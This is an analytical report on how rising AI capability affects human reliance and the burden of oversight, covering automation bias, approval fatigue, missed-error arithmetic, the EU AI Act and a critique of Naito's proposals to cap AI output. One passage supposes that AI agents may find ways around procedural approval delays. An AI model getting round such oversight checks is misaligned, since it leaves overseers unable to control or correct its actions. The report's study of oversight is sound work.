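# How rising AI capability affects human reliance and the burden of oversight

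## What reliance and oversight burden mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to monitor an AI system, judge its output and step in when something is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight has to be deliberate, which means an organisation must give someone the task, the training and the means to intervene. In practice, oversight is often one person reading and approving what a system has produced. Engineers and psychologists have studied such arrangements for decades, especially in aircraft and power stations. Large language models (LLMs), which write text and computer code on request, have made oversight an issue in offices and clinics too. As these systems improve, people tend to give them more work and may check the results less, but a doctor, lawyer or engineer is still responsible for the remaining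 errors.

### The terms, in one hospital case

Emergency doctors write a discharge note for each patient they send home, and an LLM can write the first draft. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote notes with such a system, and the researchers audited 50 of its drafts. They found six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in.

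An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do. Turning an emergency record into a readable note, for example, takes considerable capability. Reliability is how rarely the system makes mistakes on the tasks people give it, and it can lag behind capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI performance "jagged" because leading systems excel at some hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones.

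Reliance is acting on an AI system's output, with or without checking it. All six physicians relied on the drafts. Overreliance is accepting wrong output when a reasonable check would have caught the mistake. The sixth physician's note fits this definition, since the other five caught the same mistake about the splint. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is a state of mind, because a doctor may distrust a draft and still sign it to save time.

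Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what the aid fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI, and a clinic would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the effect may differ in size in practice. The finding that experience reduced the effect without eliminating it is probably more durable.

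Nominal review is approval without real scrutiny. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes one form of it among people who use AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and pause to ask permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls "approval fatigue".

An outsider can seldom tell nominal review from honest review that failed. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians found the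 drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. A doctor who sent a draft unedited may not have read it properly, or may have read it and seen nothing wrong.

It is sensible for a doctor to rewrite drafts less as they get better, so more reliance is not in itself an error. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions towards a quality standard, changing 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the text that other physicians had written. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who did not know who had written each summary rated the AI's above the doctors' for accuracy, completeness and clinical usefulness. The six omissions in the discharge drafts also seem less serious given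 that, when the same six physicians wrote those notes by hand, 21 of the 36 left out the same item. Relying too little is also a failure, called underreliance, because people who ignore good output lose its benefit.

### Three meanings of "burden"

The burden of oversight can mean the effort per output, which is the skilled time a reviewer needs to check one output to the required depth. It can also mean the total effort, which is the effort per output multiplied by the number of outputs, or the gap between the effort that proper checking requires and the effort that reviewers supply.

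The time needed to check each item can fall while the total checking time rises. Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 AI-written summaries a month and each takes three minutes to check, for a total of 50 hours. A better system cuts the check to two minutes, and the clinic, pleased with it, now produces 4,000 summaries a month. Checking them takes 133 hours, more than double the original total, even though each check takes a third less time. If the clinic's review capacity, meaning the skilled time it has available for checking, is 60 hours, then 73 hours of required checking don't get done, even if every summary is signed.

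Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from mixing these quantities. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's summary of the results, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), reports that AI drafts often missed clinical context and in some cases could add editing work, which is a measure of effort per item. Yet 80% of the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues agreed that AI drafts reduced their cognitive workload. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same split in real pilots, where many clinicians felt less burdened but objective time savings were inconsistent.

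A doctor's work feels lighter when a draft needs little checking, but also when the doctor checks it less than it needs. Workload surveys cannot separate the two, which is a reason for some caution in treating them as evidence that oversight has become easier. However, doctors in the scoping review's pilots do not appear to have approved every draft without checking it. Few clinicians used the drafts, and those drafts nearly always needed edits before sending.

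### Counting missed errors

A simple account ties these ideas together. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, p the error rate (the share of outputs that contain an error) and d the detection rate (the share of those errors that reviewers catch). Then:

missed errors = V × p × (1 − d)

If 5% of 1,000 outputs contain an error, there are 50 errors. Reviewers who detect 80% of them catch 40 and miss 10. Now suppose the AI improves until only 1% of outputs contain an error, people give it four times as much work, and reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only half. The table compares that case with two others in which only one of the last two changes happens.

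| Situation | V | p | Errors made | d | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better AI, more volume, weaker checking | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Better AI, weaker checking only | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better AI, more volume only | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 80% | 8 |

Missed errors double even though the AI errs a fifth as often. With these numbers, the doubling requires both the extra volume and the weaker checking. To keep missed errors at 10 across 4,000 outputs, reviewers would have to catch 75% of the errors. The individual patient is still better off than before, because the chance that a given summary contains an uncorrected error has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Whether the change is good therefore depends partly on whether one considers each patient or the hospital as a whole, and on what the 3,000 additional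 summaries are worth.

Real values for p depend heavily on the unit. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites overall error rates of about 1% to 3% for AI scribes, which turn a spoken consultation into a note, and a separate evaluation that found invented content at a rate of 1.5% across nearly 13,000 sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.5% chance of containing an invention, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a d of 25% to 35%. Four errors and 20 doctors are too small a sample for a reliable general figure, but the 50% in the example is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

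The formula also gives every error the same weight. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate", which could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment. Another, in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to worsening control of the disease, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. In a high-loss domain, a field in which an error can cause severe or irreversible harm, it would be better to weight each missed error by the harm it could cause. The formula also omits the harm that reviewers do when they "correct" output that was right. Even so, it shows that we need to know how V, p and d change together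 as AI improves.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic reason to expect d to fall comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses control rooms and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

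Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

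Her deeper objection is that the operator may not know enough to check the computer's decisions. A computer that applies fully specified rules works faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can verify its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement, and Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". Taking over is also hard, because an emergency calls for more skill than usual, while skills and working knowledge fade without use, a point that recent studies of AI users have taken up. Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

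Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's experiments. It concerns systems such as reactors, where operators must respond in real time, whereas a discharge note can be read later. The part about real-time checking therefore applies better to AI agents that act while someone watches than to written summaries. The vigilance problem carries over more easily to written work, where a reviewer may read hundreds of sound drafts for each bad one. So does the problem of judging a system that outperforms the reviewer. Bainbridge also reported a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

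### Who takes the blame

A person monitoring an automated system may be blamed for failing at a task that nobody could do well. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system is held responsible for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

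After three accidents, public attention focused on the human operators, although equipment had also failed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but managers had ignored filters that repeatedly clogged. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the crew to fly the plane. It crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The two pilots at the controls had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. American coverage focused on their confusion, though Airbus had already begun to replace that type of sensor. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention turned to the safety driver.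 The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had switched off the vehicle's own automatic braking.

Elish does not claim that operators do nothing wrong; those at Three Mile Island plainly made the accident worse. The pattern also does not always hold. Technicians who gave massive overdoses with the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s largely escaped blame, because they could not have known about the software fault and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish studies how the public, mainly in America, perceives blame, so her argument does not settle whether a court would hold a doctor liable for a faulty AI summary. But it does describe the position of a doctor who has 60 hours to do 133 hours of checking, and who therefore has what Gaube and colleagues call "the responsibility, but not the agency, to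 prevent harm".

### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

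Article 14 sets no minimum time per item, no detection rate and no ceiling on how many outputs one person may approve. It requires only that oversight measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and questions how well anyone can enforce a duty to enable awareness of it.

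The duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervisory structures. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and migration among the areas covered by the stand-alone group.

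### Four positions

People who agree that oversight is under strain disagree about how to fix it. Some argue, in line with Naito's supervision paradox, that more capable AI overloads the people who must check it, so organisations should limit its use where errors would do the most harm. Others, including Mitchell and colleagues, would support overseers by training them, protecting their attention and giving them tools that suit human limits. A more technical group would have machines do the checking, using either other AI systems or proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal proof. Others would drop human review wherever AI makes fewer errors than people do.

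## The argument that more capable AI should be used less where errors are costly

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argues that better AI can be a reason to use less of it where errors are costly. Hiroki Naito works at the UTIE Research Institute, part of the Japanese company UTIE Instruments, and posted four versions of the paper between 19 and 30 March 2026. The argument is theoretical and describes what follows if certain constraints hold together. Naito does not estimate how fast any of the quantities involved change.

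The argument applies only to fields where errors cause great loss and nobody can check correctness formally or mechanically. Naito's examples include advanced medicine, national security, economic policy and judicial decisions. The argument does not apply to low-risk work such as brainstorming, or to mathematical proofs, programs that a machine can check against a specification, and fields where statistics can supply an external standard. It also assumes that people's job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

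### The three constraints

Naito starts from three constraints. First, legal liability stays with people or the companies they control, because no major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Second, people can scrutinise only so much information in a given time. Naito calls this limit C_max and bases it on research into attention, working memory and vigilance. Third, the volume of AI output, V, keeps growing, because cheaper models make new uses profitable and competition pushes firms to adopt them.

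Naito argues that training and better tools might shift C_max a little but would not change its order of magnitude, and that somebody would have to check the tools as well. Once V exceeds C_max, review becomes nominal and the reviewers end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. Naito doubts that the law will adapt in time. Cars and aircraft developed slowly enough for regulators to follow because refining steel, testing engines and building factories all took time. AI output has no such physical constraint, and legislatures and courts work no faster than before.

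The liability premise is fairly uncontroversial, but the claim about volume needs evidence, and the fourth version of the paper supplies some. Naito counted papers on one preprint site in six fields where people can do all the work on a computer and six that need physical work, such as soil science. From 2022 to 2025, output in the physical fields roughly tripled, mostly because the site grew. Output quadrupled in theoretical computing and statistics, two computer-based fields that the AI boom was unlikely to have filled with new researchers. Naito attributes the difference, a factor of about 1.3, to AI. In the abstract, Naito writes that this preliminary evidence confirms what drives the crisis, but in the appendix, only that the results are consistent with the theory and are not a definitive test. The results come from a single site and measure how much people publish, not how well anyone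 reviews it.

### How reviewers' standards might drift

The most distinctive step in Naito's argument is that exposure to AI text changes reviewers' sense of what sound output looks like. A chemical plant operator can compare a temperature with a written normal range, but a doctor reading a draft note must rely on this sense. AI text follows more regular patterns than human text, and some theories hold that the brain constantly predicts what comes next and adjusts when it is wrong. On those theories, someone who reads a lot of AI text comes to treat its patterns as normal. The text then feels easier to read and causes less unease, so a wrong fact in a familiar-looking sentence is less likely to stand out.

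Unlike a lapse of attention, this would affect even a reviewer who reads every word. Naito calls the reviewer's reduced capacity C_eff, for "effective", and suggests that it can fall well below C_max. Reviewers might get better at choosing among the options an AI offers while getting worse at noticing a danger that isn't mentioned in any of them. For example, a doctor could become good at choosing between two suggested diagnoses but less likely to think of a third.

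The evidence for drift is indirect. Naito cites studies in which people who wrote with LLMs used less varied words and sentences, and a review of 35 studies in which explanations and feedback did not reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept too much of a system's advice. Neither finding shows that months of reading AI text make a careful reviewer catch fewer errors, and Naito acknowledges that the paper is not a completed long-term study. A direct test would plant errors in documents and compare reviewers with long and short exposure to AI text, giving both groups the same time per document. Longer exposure could help or hurt, because reviewers also learn which mistakes a particular system tends to make.

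The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises a related concern about the EU's AI Act, whose oversight rules largely assume a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. A law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so.

### Why penalties might arrive late and all at once

Many accounts of regulation assume that errors come to light, somebody pays for them, and the cost slows further expansion. Naito writes this as:

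dV/dt = F(V) − g(E)

The left side is the rate at which AI output grows. F(V) is the commercial pressure to expand, E is the accumulated error, and g(E) is the penalty, which includes lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost reputation. If the penalty rises smoothly with E, growth stops when F(V) = g(E).

However, penalties follow only from errors that somebody has noticed. Reviewers whose standards have drifted catch far fewer errors than the AI makes, so internal quality reports look good and g stays close to zero while E builds up. When E passes a critical level, the penalty arrives suddenly. Naito gives the example of a legal document with an AI error that causes no trouble until a lawsuit exposes it, when it may void the contract and lead to damages and sanctions. Such a case also prompts people to look for similar errors elsewhere. Lawmakers respond, but by the time they finish, AI use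 has expanded in another field and the cycle begins again. Naito connects this pattern to Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which treats serious accidents as an expected feature of complex, tightly connected systems.

Errors could plausibly build up unnoticed, but Naito assumes the sudden threshold and does not derive it. Undetected errors could also surface one at a time, as different patients or clients encounter them, so that the penalty rises gradually. Courts offer a partial counterexample, because judges are responding to invented citations case by case, without waiting for a crisis. A later paper on how to design limits (Naito 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*) reports a growing number of court decisions about such citations since a lawyer filed some in *Mata v. Avianca*. Invented citations are easy to prove, though, unlike many poor medical judgements, so sudden shocks may be more likely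 in fields where harm is hard to trace to its cause.

### From growing losses to a cap

Naito defines expected loss as p × N × L, where p is the chance that an error gets through, N is the number of outputs and L is the loss from each error. Conventional risk models treat these three as independent. In Naito's account, growth in AI output raises N directly, raises p as reviewers' standards drift, and makes L jump when many hidden errors surface together. Expected loss therefore "diverges", meaning it grows without limit.

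Naito responds to the objection that better AI makes fewer errors by arguing that people check less carefully as AI improves, so the share of errors that gets past both the AI and its reviewers may not fall. Even if it does fall, the number of decisions may grow fast enough that total errors rise. In an example added in the paper's second version, a drug regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, or one a year. AI then raises the number of applications to 100,000, while better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%, so the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year.

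Naito then asks which of the three constraints anybody can change. The law fixes liability and biology fixes C_max, which leaves only V. The conclusion is:

V_eff = min(V, C_max)

In other words, an institution should let through all the AI output on offer, up to the amount people can review. Naito expects institutions to exclude autonomous AI altogether from the highest-risk work, such as life-and-death medical judgements and the design of nuclear reactors.

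### The proposed measures and how they changed

The first version of *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) proposes four measures:

- a daily cap on how many AI-assisted tasks one person may approve
- a ban on approving several AI outputs at once
- a forced delay before the approval button becomes active
- a ceiling on the share of a process that AI may handle, and on how much it may produce in a given time

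In the third version, Naito replaced the forced delay with task rotation, in which reviewers regularly switch between kinds of work so that their standards have less time to drift. Three days later, the fourth version kept rotation and brought back a form of enforced waiting. It requires people to verify their identity for each submission or approval, then wait a minimum time before the next. Naito argues that AI agents may find ways around ordinary procedural delays but cannot automate a verified person or the passing of time. Naito has not tested any of these measures.

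The main derivation stayed the same across versions, but the claim in the abstract became stronger. In the first version, limiting output is "the variable available" for containing losses, and in the fourth it is "the sole variable available".

The declaration of interests also changed. The first two versions state that Naito is the chief executive of UTIE Instruments, which sells advice on AI governance, and that the paper promotes no specific product. The last two declare no conflict of interest, though they still name the company as Naito's affiliation and as the funder. The company could gain business if organisations came to believe that their human review was failing. This is a reason to check how far the cited studies support the premises, though it does not affect whether the derivation is valid.

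Sciety, a site that gathers public evaluations of preprints, showed no evaluation or discussion of *The Supervision Paradox*. The objections below are therefore this report's own analysis, except where Naito has conceded a point.

### When do losses grow?

In the earlier formula for missed errors, V × p × (1 − d), p is the AI's own error rate. Naito uses p for the chance that an error gets past everybody, which corresponds to p × (1 − d) in that formula. Missed errors grow only if V × (1 − d) rises by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls.

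The result of the drug example depends on its numbers, which Naito chose for illustration. Applications rise a hundredfold and the error rate falls tenfold, so harmful approvals rise tenfold. If applications had risen only tenfold, harmful approvals would have stayed at one a year, and a fivefold rise would have halved them. The example also leaves out the useful drugs among the 99,000 extra applications. The argument may not apply to drug approval at all, since regulators judge drugs largely by statistical evidence from clinical trials.

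In this formula, drift in reviewers' standards can increase losses only up to a limit, because reviewers cannot catch fewer than zero errors. If reviewers who catch 80% of errors stopped catching any, the share missed would rise fivefold, from 20% to 100%. That would be serious in a hospital, but any further increase would have to come from higher volume or a higher AI error rate. Losses can grow without limit only if volume grows faster than the AI's error rate falls.

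Naito expects failures to increase because the volume, V, grows nonlinearly while the error rate, p, approaches zero without reaching it. But p could fall fast enough to offset the growth in V. If the AI's error rate halves every year while volume doubles, V × p stays constant. Naito states explicitly in *Flow-by-Flow* that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between fields.

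Volume is also limited in some fields. The number of discharges, for example, limits how many discharge notes a hospital can write. In the April version of *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), Naito similarly accepts that where a bounded group such as physicians or judges uses AI, growth levels off once all of them have adopted it, and stronger supervision may be enough. Naito sees a need for limits where anyone can submit work, as with patent applications. This narrows the argument considerably, because the March paper had placed life-and-death medical judgements among the areas from which institutions would exclude autonomous AI.

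### What the theorem on hallucination establishes

Naito relies on a theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli to show that errors can never disappear. According to Naito, they proved that LLMs cannot learn every computable function, meaning every input-output rule a computer program could follow. Bigger models and more data therefore cannot eliminate hallucination, the production of false content.

A result of this kind covers all computable tasks together, so it implies that any given model will fail at some task. It doesn't show that summarising hospital records is such a task, or how often the model will fail at it. Ordinary software has a similar limit. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running, but programs can do this for many of the programs people write.

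If AI's error rate in a field could never fall below some positive minimum, losses would grow without limit as volume grew. The theorem, as Naito describes it, does not establish such a minimum. The claim that the error rate is never exactly zero is much weaker, since the rate could improve from one in a million to one in a billion without ever reaching zero.

The theorem also covers only the model, whereas Naito defines p as the chance that an error gets past both the model and the reviewer. If reviewers caught every error, p would be zero however often the model failed. Real reviewers miss some errors, but a theorem about LLMs can't establish how many.

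Naito's better argument for a floor is that fields such as medicine and diplomacy are not closed systems and the available information is incomplete. If nobody recorded a patient's allergy, an AI summary of the record will omit it however capable the model becomes. Some errors of this type may well be permanent. However, a reviewer who compares the summary with the same record will miss the allergy too, so matching output to review capacity would not help much unless the reviewer also goes back to the patient.

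### Is volume the only thing anyone can change?

Naito's claim that only V is adjustable depends on the choice of three constraints. People can influence other quantities in the formula for expected loss, and the limit on human capacity is less rigid than it looks.

C_max is a ceiling for one person, but an institution can employ more people. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito accepts that training, tools and hiring can raise an organisation's review capacity, but argues that capacity grows too slowly to match AI output that grows by a percentage every year. This position is stronger than the March one, but it depends on how fast capacity and output grow rather than on a biological limit. The April version of *Flow-by-Flow* also softens the wording, calling volume the "most directly controllable variable".

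Reviewers' ability to detect errors can also change, and several of Naito's own measures depend on this. A forced delay gives reviewers time to think, a ban on batch approval makes them check items one by one, and task rotation is supposed to reset their standards. The fourth version of the paper also cites a mathematical model by Park, Kim and Han in which regular practice largely preserves people's abilities. An organisation could add sentinel tasks, which contain planted errors, to test and reward reviewers' attention.

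Naito's formula includes L, the harm from an error, but the list of things anyone can change omits it. L depends heavily on whether people can undo the harm. A software company can release an AI-written change to 1% of its users and withdraw it if something breaks, but a surgeon cannot undo an operation. Where reversal is possible, halving the average harm per error reduces expected loss as much as halving the volume, and the organisation keeps all of the output. The case for limiting volume is therefore strongest where harm is irreversible and detection is hard to improve.

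### A cap stops growth before it shrinks use

The formula V_eff = min(V, C_max) caps use at human capacity, which reduces use only if current volume is already above capacity or if capacity later falls. It does not imply the claim in the paper's title that growing capability "necessitates usage contraction".

The clinic with 60 hours of review time a month shows the difference. At three minutes per summary, it can review 1,200 summaries, so a cap would not affect the 1,000 it produces. A better AI system then cuts the check to two minutes, and the clinic would like to produce 4,000 summaries. The cap now allows 1,800, which is less than half of what the clinic wants but 80% more than it produced before the AI improved.

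Use would shrink if the reviewers' standards drifted badly enough. If drift halved the clinic's effective capacity to 30 hours, the cap would allow only 900 summaries, fewer than at the start. For an organisation that begins within its capacity, the prediction that use will shrink therefore depends on drift, the part of the argument with the least direct evidence. A milder reading is that institutions will allow a smaller share of possible AI output as AI becomes able to produce more. That follows more easily from the formula, but it is compatible with steady growth in actual use.

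Drift would also complicate the cap. Reviewers who work at full capacity still read AI text all day, so their standards could keep drifting after the cap takes effect. A limit based on C_max would then be too high, and the institution would have to keep measuring reviewers' performance and lower the limit to match. In the threshold model, a cap only delays the shock if E is a running total that nothing reduces. If the critical level is 1,000 hidden errors, an institution that misses 20 a month reaches it in 50 months, and one whose cap reduces that to 10 a month reaches it in 100. To stay below the critical level, the institution would have to find and correct old errors as well as limit new ones.

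The derivation also includes losses but omits benefits. If the only aim were to minimise expected loss, the best volume of AI output would be zero, not C_max. Capping output at review capacity makes sense only if reviewed output is worth having and unreviewed output is not. Suppose reviewers check as much as they properly can, and each unchecked output brings a benefit of $50. With an error rate of 1%, blocking the unchecked output is worthwhile only if an average error costs more than $5,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that threshold rises to $50,000. On this simple calculation, better AI narrows the range of work for which a cap is justified, which is the opposite of Naito's conclusion. The cost of an average error could still far exceed this threshold in work where a single error can kill somebody or shut down a power grid, but even there a cap could do harm if people would make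 more errors doing the same work without AI.

### What firms would choose

Naito calls limiting output the "rational equilibrium" for decision-makers and does not present this as a normative or ethical claim. He writes in the paper's abstract that autonomous use in high-loss fields "will contract". But a firm deciding how much AI to use weighs its own gains and losses, while patients, clients and the public may bear much of the harm. A company that goes bankrupt also pays only part of the damages it owes.

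Voluntary restraint is even less likely in the threshold model. While errors stay hidden, the penalty is close to zero, and a firm that limits its output loses business to competitors that do not. A far-sighted firm might hold back because it expects the shock, but managers have little reason to if they expect to have left by then or think their competitors will be caught first. The model therefore predicts that firms will expand until a crisis and contract only afterwards.

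Naito concedes much of this. The second version of the paper added that most organisations strengthen supervision instead of limiting output, which Naito calls a governance failure. In all four versions, Naito acknowledges that short-term profit, competition and internal politics can prevent a firm from adopting limits, and describes companies that would accept a 0.1% chance of a serious and expensive incident because the gains in the other 99.9% of cases outweigh it. These concessions reduce the claim that use will contract to a claim that society would be better off if it did, which depends on the benefits that the derivation leaves out.

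Naito cites the EU's AI Act as evidence that institutions are already moving towards limits, saying that it effectively restricts the flow of high-risk uses. The Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems, but Article 14 sets no ceiling on how many outputs a person may approve, so a company could meet its requirements and still expand its use of AI. If firms will not limit themselves, a regulator, an insurer or a professional body would have to set the cap, and it would need to know how much each firm's reviewers can properly check, which firms have an incentive to overstate.

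## How a limit on the flow of AI output would work

A flow limit caps how much AI-assisted work may enter review or be approved in a given period. *Flow-by-Flow*, which Naito first posted in April 2026 and later revised, is the most detailed proposal for such a limit. It would have the institution that receives the work apply the limit. A patent office, court or journal knows how many reviewers it has and how long past cases took, so it can restrict what enters review without relying on what submitters report about their own checking. A regulator that capped each firm's AI output would depend on figures that firms have reasons to inflate.

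The March paper compared human capacity with the number of outputs, so a patent application with three claims and ten pages counted the same as one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited documents. Naito now measures load as V × L, where V is the volume of output and L is the human effort each item takes. (In the earlier formula for expected loss, L stood for the harm from an error.) Reviewers can cope as long as the load stays within their capacity, and a few demanding items can overload them as easily as many simple ones.

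Naito divides the effort per item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out whether a statement is a fact, an inference or an opinion, to know which standard applies. Judgment means checking the statement against that standard, and response is the work that follows, such as drafting a rejection or patching software. Naito argues that more accurate AI mainly tempts people to skip judgment and adds to the responses. Of 100 outputs, 30 go on to the next stage if the model is 30% accurate, and 99 if it is 99% accurate. The extra 69 are a burden, but they are also correct results that an institution might gladly hire people to handle.

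The claim that effort per item will keep rising is weaker than the claim about volume, and Naito accepts that it is more a prediction than a finding. The main evidence is that people can now barely tell AI text from human text, which is a different task from deciding whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion.

### Where the proposal applies

Naito thinks flow limits are needed only where four conditions all hold. The first is that errors cause severe losses, and the second is that neither formal proof nor statistics can settle whether the work is correct. The third is that anyone can submit work, so no institution controls how many people produce it. The fourth is that the load grows at a compound rate.

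A hospital's discharge notes don't meet the last two conditions, because only its own doctors write them and the number of patients limits how many they write. If the 4,000 summaries a month in the earlier clinic example cover every patient, the shortfall of 73 checking hours, though serious, stays the same each month, and the clinic can close it permanently by hiring enough reviewers. By contrast, a patent office that hired enough reviewers for this year's applications would be short again next year.

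The limit would apply to some uses of AI within a field and not to others. Naito contrasts AI-enabled landmines, which armies have to manufacture and lay, with autonomous cyberattacks, which almost anyone might launch. In civil courts, the proposal would cover AI-written lawsuits, because anyone can file a complaint, but not AI tools for judges, whose number is fixed. The same distinction could apply in a hospital, where the number of discharge notes is bounded but patients can use AI to write longer and more frequent messages to their doctors.

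### Why load overtakes capacity

The case for limiting flow rather than adding reviewers rests on a short piece of mathematics, which Naito calls Proposition 1. Set the load at the start to 1 and the review capacity to s, so that s = 2 describes an institution working at half capacity. The load grows by a share g each year. Capacity rises by the same amount every year, a share a of its starting level. After t years the load is (1 + g)^t and capacity is s(1 + at), so the load catches up when:

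(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

If an institution starts with a load of 1 and a capacity of 2, and each year its load grows 30% while its capacity rises by 15% of the starting level, load will exceed capacity after about 4.7 years. After four years the load is 2.86 and capacity is 3.2. After five years the load is 3.71 and capacity is 3.5.

The load would eventually exceed capacity at any positive growth rate. Capacity grows by 0.3 every year, while the load grows by 0.3 in the first year and 0.86 in the fifth, because each year's 30% increase applies to a larger total. A lower growth rate or a larger staff would only delay the point at which the load exceeds capacity.

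Adding capacity and slowing growth postpone overload by different amounts. If capacity stayed flat, the time to overload would be ln s / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm, s is the ratio of capacity to current load, and g is the load's annual growth rate. Doubling capacity would add the time the load takes to double, about 2.6 years at 30% growth, regardless of how large the staff already was. Halving the growth rate would nearly double the whole period. Naito therefore says that investment in capacity extends the time only logarithmically, while a lower growth rate extends it hyperbolically.

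The table shows the full equation's results for the institution at half capacity and for two busier ones, assuming capacity rises each year by 15% of its starting level.

| Share of capacity in use at the start | Years to overload | If capacity doubles | If load growth halves to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

For an institution at half capacity, slower growth is clearly better than extra staff. At 80% the two are nearly equal, and at 90% doubling the staff gives an extra year. Slower growth takes time to have an effect, and an institution that is almost full has little time. Many institutions that complain of AI submissions are probably closer to 90% than to half capacity, so Naito's ranking of the remedies may not hold where the need is most urgent.

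The comparison also leaves out the drawbacks of each remedy. Doubling capacity in this equation also doubles the yearly additions to it. If the institution doubled its staff once but then hired the same number of people a year as before, overload at half capacity would arrive after about 6.9 years instead of 8.4. If load growth were halved, the load by year 12.5 would be 5.7 times its starting level, compared with almost 27 times without the limit, so nearly four-fifths of the work that people would have submitted would have gone elsewhere or never existed. Whether this is a loss depends on how much of that work was worth reviewing.

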